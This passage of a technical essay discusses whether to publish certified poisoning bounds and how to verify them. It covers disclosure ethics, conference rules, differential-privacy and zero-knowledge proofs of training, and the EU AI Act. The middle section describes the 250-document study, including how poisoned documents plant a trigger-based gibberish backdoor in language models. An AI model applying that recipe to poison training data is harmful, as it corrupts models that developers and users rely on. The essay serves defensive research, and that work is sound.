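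Coordinated disclosure also requires someone to notify. An operator who computes her own radii already knows them, and a benchmark model has no users to protect. Disclosure fits best when an outsider computes a bound for someone else's model. Even then, the developer could reasonably reply that there is nothing to fix, because a low bound may come from a weak proof. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes exposed something much closer to an ordinary software flaw, since it worked against a program whose developers could respond.

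### Publishing the attack and hiding the certificate

Gosch and colleagues argue briefly for publishing, saying they strongly believe that research on the limits of existing models makes models safer and know of no direct risks from their work. They offer no evidence about how attackers or operators use published bounds.

The conclusion is still plausible for their own release, because all their models were benchmarks. An attacker could learn from the results that graph networks that sum their neighbours' features had the lowest certified accuracy, and look for targets built that way. But operators can use the same finding to choose another design, and unlike the attacker they already know which design they use. This argument doesn't extend to a list of radii for a fraud detector in daily use, because attackers would learn about one particular target while other operators would learn almost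 nothing.

Cullen and colleagues published an attack, so they had more to justify. In their impact statement, they cite a consensus among security researchers that responsible disclosure improves security, and add that researchers always publish new attacks. Common practice doesn't show that publishing attacks is wise. "Responsible disclosure" usually means coordinated disclosure, but they mention no advance notice or delay, so in practice this was full disclosure. Deciding whom to notify would have been hard because the attack applies to a whole family of methods.

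Their best evidence for openness is that earlier researchers uncovered data poisoning, backdoors, model stealing and transfer attacks, "all of which can now be protected against". That claim is too optimistic for poisoning. When Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences against their own attack, the best one stopped it for only one of four targets.

Releasing attack code is compatible with telling operators to hide their certificates. The code is general, and researchers can use it to test how tight their bounds are, while a deployed model's certificate is specific to that model. Kerckhoffs's principle similarly separates a public method from a secret key.

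A certificate would make a poor secret key, though, because an operator can easily replace a stolen key but has to change her model to get a different certificate. Cullen and colleagues claim only that secrecy would make attacks more difficult and resource-intensive, not that it would prevent them.

They overstate their case when they call the security of certificates "illusory" against an attacker who knows or can reconstruct them, since their own attack didn't break any certificate.

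Their advice also becomes less strict when they move beyond the test-time certificates they studied. They say at the start of the paper that certificates must not be released, but near the end they ask researchers working on any future certificate, including those against backdoors, to "seriously consider" the risk of publication. The milder request fits the evidence better because they ran no poisoning experiments.

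### Impact statements and conference rules

Other certification papers give the question little space. Sabanayagam and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Gosch and colleagues in a similarly short ethics statement. Rose and Oprea's 2026 paper has no ethics or impact statement between its conclusion and its references.

Rose and Oprea had something to discuss because they want to describe the whole region of attacks that a prediction withstands, across all the attacks' separate limits. Most earlier poisoning certificates give a single radius.

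If an operator published such a region for a deployed model, an attacker who could poison 50 images would know how far he had to alter them before the guarantee lapsed. The operator could use the same information to decide whether to limit the number of images per account or to reject images that look altered. The region would help both sides more than a single radius would. The paper reports only benchmark results, so it doesn't create this risk itself, but others may apply the method to deployed models.

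Conference rules help explain why such statements are brief or missing. In 2025, ICML, a major machine learning conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, but let them use a stock statement from the paper template if they saw nothing unusual to discuss. Authors could therefore meet the requirement without saying who might misuse a bound.

In 2025, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, required authors to state on a checklist whether they had discussed their work's positive and negative effects on society, and whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "no" or "not applicable" and explain why. The checklist's examples of risky releases were language models, image generators and scraped datasets. A list of radii for a deployed filter is none of these, so authors would have had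 to notice the risk themselves.

For its 2025 edition, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required authors to discuss the ethics of their research and explain how they complied with its open science policy. The conference expected them to share data and code by default or justify withholding them. It also expected them to consider the people their work could harm and explain how they handled any vulnerabilities they had found.

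Under these rules, researchers who publish a certification paper would have a reason to share code and benchmark data, but they could withhold radii for a company's filter if they explained the risk. None of the three conferences had a rule specifically about certified bounds, so authors and reviewers would have to decide whether a particular bound resembles a vulnerability.

### The 250-document study

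Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave a fuller defence of publication in October 2025. It had completed a poisoning study with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The partners called the study the largest of its kind so far. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

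Earlier studies of this kind usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so the same share means more poison. For example, 0.01% of 260 billion tokens is 26 million tokens. The study tested whether attackers need more documents as models and datasets grow.

The researchers chose a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever "SUDO" in angle brackets appeared in a prompt and behave normally otherwise. To make each poisoned document, they took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary training document, then added the trigger followed by 400 to 900 random tokens. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and they could test for it without further training. An attacker might place such triggers on a website to make models fail when they read it.

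They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. To separate the effects of model size and amount of data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

To measure the backdoor's effect, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its responses, which is high when the tokens are improbable. An increase of more than 50 was enough to show that the text had clearly deteriorated.

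With 100 poisoned documents, no model reliably acquired the backdoor. With 250, models of all four sizes did:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poison as a share of training tokens | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400–500 |
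| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400–500 |

The share of poison fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack still worked. The smallest model was affected last and least, although it had the largest share of poison and should have been the easiest to poison if the share determined success. With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared, and all four models ended with an increase of about 355 to 460.

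The runs with half and double the usual text support the same conclusion. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the total amount of text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour. Earlier research found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore safety rules than to make them produce gibberish. Later training might also remove the backdoor. The figure of 250 is therefore an upper bound on the poison needed for one simple backdoor in these models, not a general threshold for language models.

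A voting certificate against 250 inserted documents would need at least 500 models. Dividing the largest model's training text among 500 models would leave each with 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which would be 500 times smaller than the one the operator wanted.

The study doesn't contradict the lethal dose conjecture, which says that the amount of poisoning the best possible defence can tolerate grows with the amount of training data. Souly and colleagues trained the models in the ordinary way, not with the best possible defence. If both the study's result and the conjecture hold, larger datasets make stronger defences possible, but ordinary training doesn't provide them.

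### Why the researchers published

Anthropic acknowledges that the findings could encourage people to try such attacks, and gives several reasons for publishing them anyway. The most general reason is that poisoning somewhat favours defenders. An attacker has to choose the poisoned data before the developer inspects the dataset and the trained model, so a developer who knows about the danger can respond after the attacker has committed to an attack.

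This argument holds only if the developer can find the poison. The random text in this study should be fairly easy to notice, but Draganov and colleagues made poison that the filters they tested mostly missed. Moving second also doesn't help a developer who has already released a model trained on poisoned data.

The company also argues that defenders shouldn't be caught unaware by attacks they thought impossible. For example, a developer who believed that poison was dangerous only when it made up a large share of the training data might ignore a few hundred strange documents, and the study gives her a reason to look for them. It also shows researchers that they need defences against a small, constant number of poisoned documents in a huge dataset.

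Anthropic considers the result less useful to attackers, who were mainly limited by whether they could get anything into the training data. The company writes that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page bigger. This is plausible for an attacker who already has such a page. But the main experiments varied the number of documents, so they don't show that one very long page would work as well as 250 short ones.

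The same article says that needing only 250 documents makes the vulnerability "far more accessible to potential attackers". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the result gives attackers little help. The attack was equally easy before publication, but some attackers may have thought they needed millions of documents and so had no reason to try.

In its account, Anthropic does not mention giving other developers advance notice. This would have been harder to arrange than for a flaw in one company's software, because the finding concerned language models in general and nobody had a patch. Under Swire's test, the case for publication depends mainly on how much it helps developers, because the finding is also useful to attackers.

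### Enough poison and not enough poison

The study shows that a certain amount of poison was enough for an attack to succeed, whereas a certificate shows that a certain amount is not enough, so the two results affect an attacker's plans in opposite ways.

Let $T$ again be the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes an attack succeed, and $F(n)$ the attacker's estimate of the probability that $T \le n$. If he learns only that $a$ examples are enough, a plan with $n$ examples, where $n$ is less than $a$, now succeeds with probability

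$$\frac{F(n)}{F(a)} \ge F(n).$$

A plan with $a$ or more examples is certain to succeed. Therefore, learning an upper bound can only make a plan look better, while learning a certified lower bound makes it look worse or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the attacker in the earlier decision model, who can place up to 70 examples at a cost of 1 each, learns either that 40 examples are enough or that 40 are not enough:

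| What the attacker learns | Best attack | Expected gain if success is worth 200 | Expected gain if success is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 examples | 70 | −14 |
| 40 examples are enough | 40 examples | 160 | 40 |
| 40 examples are not enough | 70 examples | 30 | −30 |

The news that 40 examples are enough persuades the attacker who values success at 80 to attack, but the news that 40 are not enough gives him one more reason to stay away. (The negative figures show what he would lose by placing 70 examples.)

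The table assumes that the attacker knows how to use his 40 examples. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, each poisoned document follows the same simple pattern, which an attacker could copy. Knowing only that some unknown set of 40 examples is enough would be much less useful to him.

Defenders also learn different things from the two kinds of number. An operator who learns that 40 examples are enough knows that her filter has a problem and has a reason to act, which is the usual argument for disclosing a software flaw. A certificate doesn't reveal a problem, and she can use it privately, so the argument that disclosure forces a vendor to act gives her no reason to publish.

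An exact certificate provides both numbers, so an operator who publishes one can't defend it as only a lower bound.

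## Publishing a bound in part or to a restricted audience

An operator who has computed her filter's bounds can publish only a summary, show the details only to an auditor, or wait to publish the details until they are out of date.

### One filter reported in three ways

The figures in this example are invented. An operator tests her filter on ten legitimate messages and computes a certified radius for each verdict:

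| Message | Filter's verdict | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Bank notice | legitimate | 30 |
| Invoice | legitimate | 26 |
| Delivery update | legitimate | 22 |
| Charity appeal | spam (wrong) | 19 |
| Rental contract | legitimate | 17 |
| Doctor's reminder | legitimate | 14 |
| School letter | legitimate | 13 |
| Job offer | legitimate | 8 |
| Newsletter | legitimate | 3 |
| Contractor's bid | legitimate | 1 |

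She could instead report the same results as a certified accuracy curve:

| Poison budget | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Or she could publish a single threshold, stating that the filter is provably right on at least half of the test messages at a budget of 12.

A rival who wants the contractor's bid blocked learns from the list that the operator can guarantee the bid's delivery against only one poisoned message. He learns from the curve that two of the nine messages the filter classifies correctly have a radius below 5. If he knows nothing else about the bid, there is a 2 in 9 chance that it is one of those two. He learns almost nothing about the bid from the threshold.

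An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy doesn't need the list, because he can already see from the curve that the guarantees weaken quickly between 10 and 15 poisoned messages. He learns from the threshold only that 12 poisoned messages can't push accuracy on this test below 50%.

The bank would prefer the list, because it can't learn from either summary whether its own notice is safe. The operator could privately give each customer the radii of that customer's messages. But the rival could then pose as a customer and submit a text that closely resembles the bid.

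The list can also mislead an honest reader, because it gives the wrongly blocked charity appeal a larger radius than the rental contract. The curve leaves out the appeal.

### Four ways to hold something back

| What the operator releases | What a user can still check | What an attacker can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at a fixed budget | Whether the filter claims to meet the standard | How much damage the budget can't do; nothing about single messages |
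| An aggregate curve, rounded down | How quickly the guarantee weakens | Roughly how many radii are small, but not which |
| Per-input radii, to an auditor only | The auditor's summary | Only what the summary contains, unless the list leaks |
| The old filter's radii, after retraining | Whether earlier claims were right | Weak points that the new filter has inherited |

The pass-or-fail report works only if the operator, or an industry standard, fixes the budget in advance. Customers who could ask about any budget and any level of accuracy could reconstruct the whole curve. If they could ask about a single message, seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to find its exact radius, because a vote among 220 models has only 111 possible radii, from 0 to 110, and seven such answers can distinguish 128 values.

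An operator who rounds a curve has to round down, since reporting 64% as 65% would claim a guarantee the operator can't prove. Rounding also makes repeated releases less informative to an attacker. On a test of 1,000 messages, an exact curve moves by 0.1 percentage points when one message loses its guarantee, so an attacker who poisons the data between two releases could see small effects. Rounding to steps of ten points hides most of them, though a fall from 60% to 59.9% would appear as a fall to 50%.

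An auditor with access to the training data can recompute the votes, check that no message reached two small models, and confirm that the operator counted rewritten messages correctly. Customers then have to trust the auditor instead of the operator.

Waiting for the next training run protects the operator only if the new filter differs enough from the old one. In the vote of 24 monthly models described earlier, one model is replaced each month, which changes the gap between the classes by at most two votes and the radius by at most one model. A month-old list is therefore still nearly correct, and it takes two years to replace all the old models.

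### Differential privacy as a poisoning bound

All four choices require customers to trust somebody. Customers would need less trust if the bound depended only on the training procedure, because they would only have to know that the operator had used that procedure. Differential privacy provides such a bound.

Its original purpose is to protect the people whose data a model learns from. The operator adds random noise during training so that nobody can tell from the model whether a particular example was in the data. Let $M(D)$ be the model that results from training on dataset $D$, and let $D'$ differ from $D$ in one example. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

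$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

In the pure case, where $\delta$ is zero, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If an attacker changes $k$ examples, the single-example bound applies $k$ times, so the probability can grow by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to limit poisoning. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and training on clean mail produces a filter that blocks the bank notice 1% of the time. After four changes, the chance is at most $e^{2} \times 1\%$, or about 7%. After seven it is at most 33%, and after eight, 55%. If the operator lets many such filters vote, the notice has a certified radius of 7. If she trains only one, the bound limits the attacker's chance of success but doesn't rule it out.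 *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) presents the bound this way, as a limit on an attack's success rate.

The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the noise and other training settings, not on the contents of the mail, so publishing it reveals nothing about which messages are weak. Ma and colleagues do, however, assume that the attacker knows only the training data, the learning method and the distribution of the noise, not the noise that the operator actually draws. If he could see that noise before choosing his poison, the bound would no longer hold.

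Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner. Their attacks worked once they changed enough examples, but did less damage than the bound allows, so the bound may be as pessimistic as other incomplete certificates.

With a positive $\delta$, the guarantee for $k$ changes has an extra allowance of $\delta(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this formula to models that many users train together, where $k$ can count either changed examples or hostile users. Counting users gives the operator a bound expressed in accounts, however many messages each account sends.

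They also found that stronger privacy doesn't always protect more predictions. More noise always tightened the limit on the attacker's expected success, but too much noise made the model less accurate, and the number of certified predictions fell.

Multiplying by $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every change is a crude calculation. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces it with a privacy profile. For all $k$ changes together, the profile $\delta_k(\varepsilon)$ gives the smallest $\delta$ that is valid at each $\varepsilon$. If the winning class has at least a share $p_1$ of the votes and the runner-up at most $p_2$, the prediction is safe when

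$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta_k(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta_k(\varepsilon)\big) > 1.$$

The first term is a lower limit on the winner's share after poisoning, and the second is a lower limit on the combined share of every class except the runner-up. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead. The same framework can include noise on the test input, which extends the guarantee to backdoors.

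### Proving how a model was trained

A customer can't confirm $\varepsilon$ by testing the training service from outside. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves this by constructing a dishonest service that trains privately unless the dataset contains a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the service finds one, it runs any other training method its owner chooses. Nobody without the key can detect this by submitting datasets and inspecting the results. The poisoning bound also fails, since the keyholder could take over training with a single signed example.

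A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem by letting the operator prove a statement about secret data without revealing it. *ZKBoost* (2026), which presents a proof system for the decision-tree method XGBoost, sets three requirements for such a proof of training. An honest operator must always be able to produce a valid proof, an operator who didn't train the model as claimed must be unable to produce one, and the proof must reveal nothing else about the data or the model.

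Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, built the first such protocol for DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. At each step, DP-SGD takes a small batch of $l$ examples and computes each example's gradient $g_i$, the direction in which that example would move the model's parameters. It shortens every gradient longer than a limit $C$, then adds noise of strength $\sigma C$:

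$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{l}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{l} g_i \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

The operator and an auditor proceed as follows:

1. The operator announces the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ she intends to achieve, and the two agree on all the training settings.
2. She commits to her training data. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, which hides the data from the auditor and stops her from exchanging them later.
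3. Each side contributes a random number, and she combines the two into the seed for all the randomness in training. She can't pick convenient noise, and the auditor never sees the seed.
4. She trains the model and proves that she chose the batches, shortened the gradients, added the noise and updated the parameters as agreed, for the agreed number of steps.

This order suits a poisoning bound, because any poison is already in the envelope before the seed exists.

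The first three columns of this table give results that Shamsabadi and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10 with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The last column gives the largest $k$ for which the error rate multiplied by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ stays below 50%. This calculation treats the reported accuracy as an average over possible training runs.

| Running time | Certified $\varepsilon$ | Test accuracy | Replaced images for which average error provably stays below 50% |
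|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.18 | 80% | 5 |
| 25 hours | 0.28 | 88% | 5 |
| 100 hours | 0.55 | 91% | 3 |

An outsider who knows $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the accuracy can do this calculation without seeing the data or the model. The bounds are small, as were earlier ones for this dataset. Levine and Feizi's voting method certified half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions, which covers only four replacements. The comparison is rough because Shamsabadi and colleagues started from image features that another model had learned from public photographs, and the bound assumes nobody had poisoned those photographs.

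They used such features because proving the training of a whole network would have taken far too much computation. The proof covers only the training of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on top of these features. They also shuffled the data and split them into batches, which doesn't quite match the random sampling that the calculation of $\varepsilon$ assumes. They expect that proving the correct sampling would take little extra computation.

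The auditor learns how the operator trains the filter, but not which messages are weak. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally can't hide the training procedure, since it is part of what they prove. An attacker who obtained the training settings could build a better copy of the filter, though Koh and colleagues' tests suggest that keeping the settings secret gives little protection.

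The proof also covers only what happens after the data are in the envelope. If the operator had already mixed information from one message into several examples, one hostile message could count as several changes. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest extending the protocol to rule this out. No proof of this kind can show how many messages are hostile. Customers also need separate assurance that the filter handling their mail is the one the auditor checked.

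### Cheaper proofs

Bell and colleagues reduced the computation needed for verification by changing the training method. Checking that a model is close to the best solution of a problem takes much less work than finding that solution. Their method solves a series of problems and adds noise after each one. Each problem uses a smaller part of the data than the last and has a stronger penalty for moving away from the previous solution. The verifier checks one gradient per example and, for a dataset of 60,000 examples, 16 rounds of noise. On a problem the size of MNIST, verification took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach.

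The method works only for convex problems, such as logistic regression, so it doesn't cover neural networks. In principle, anyone could check a public record of the proof if both sides used a trusted source of public randomness. The researchers' implementation doesn't allow such public checking because of the software toolkit they used.

For large models, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, use secure hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs. They report that such proofs can increase the computation needed for training more than 1,000-fold, even for a model with 10 million parameters. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Training entirely inside one took 8 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training on their language-model tasks. Ge and colleagues therefore compute the gradients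 on ordinary graphics processors, keep the noise and the model's parameters in the secure part, and recompute a random sample of the gradients there. This added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee, because the random checks catch a trainer who cheats often but may miss one who cheats rarely. In the experiments, cheating in fewer than 50 training steps, which was under 1% of the steps for the language models, gave the trainer little extra accuracy and leaked no measurable additional information about the training data. The experiments tested accuracy and privacy, so they don't show that a poisoning bound would still hold after the same amount of cheating.

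Cryptographic proofs could also cover the voting certificates from earlier sections. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes how a provider could compute any function of its private data or model and prove that the published output is correct. That function could check whether certified accuracy at a budget of 12 is at least 50%. The operator would have to prove that each of her 220 models was trained only on its own part of the data, and then that the votes were counted correctly. She would reveal only a pass or fail, which customers could verify. If the small models were decision trees, a system like *ZKBoost* might produce the training proofs. Neither paper reports a proof of a poisoning certificate.

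### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions of use. That paragraph does not mention robustness or poisoning, though other articles may add to what the instructions must contain.

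The European Commission's *Article 15* page, whose summary isn't legally binding, lists data poisoning among the attacks that providers should take measures to prevent. It adds that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. A provider could use a certificate as one such measure, but the summary doesn't call for one.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk systems built into products covered by existing EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, Article 15 applies from 2 August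 2028.

A model that assesses loan applicants falls within one of these areas, but an ordinary spam filter does not. From December 2027, the loan model's provider will have to declare its accuracy in the accompanying instructions. The provider could add the model's certified accuracy at a stated poison budget, and paragraph 3 does not require a radius for each applicant. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which could eventually give providers a common budget to report against. Because the instructions come with the product, the provider should assume that attackers can read them.
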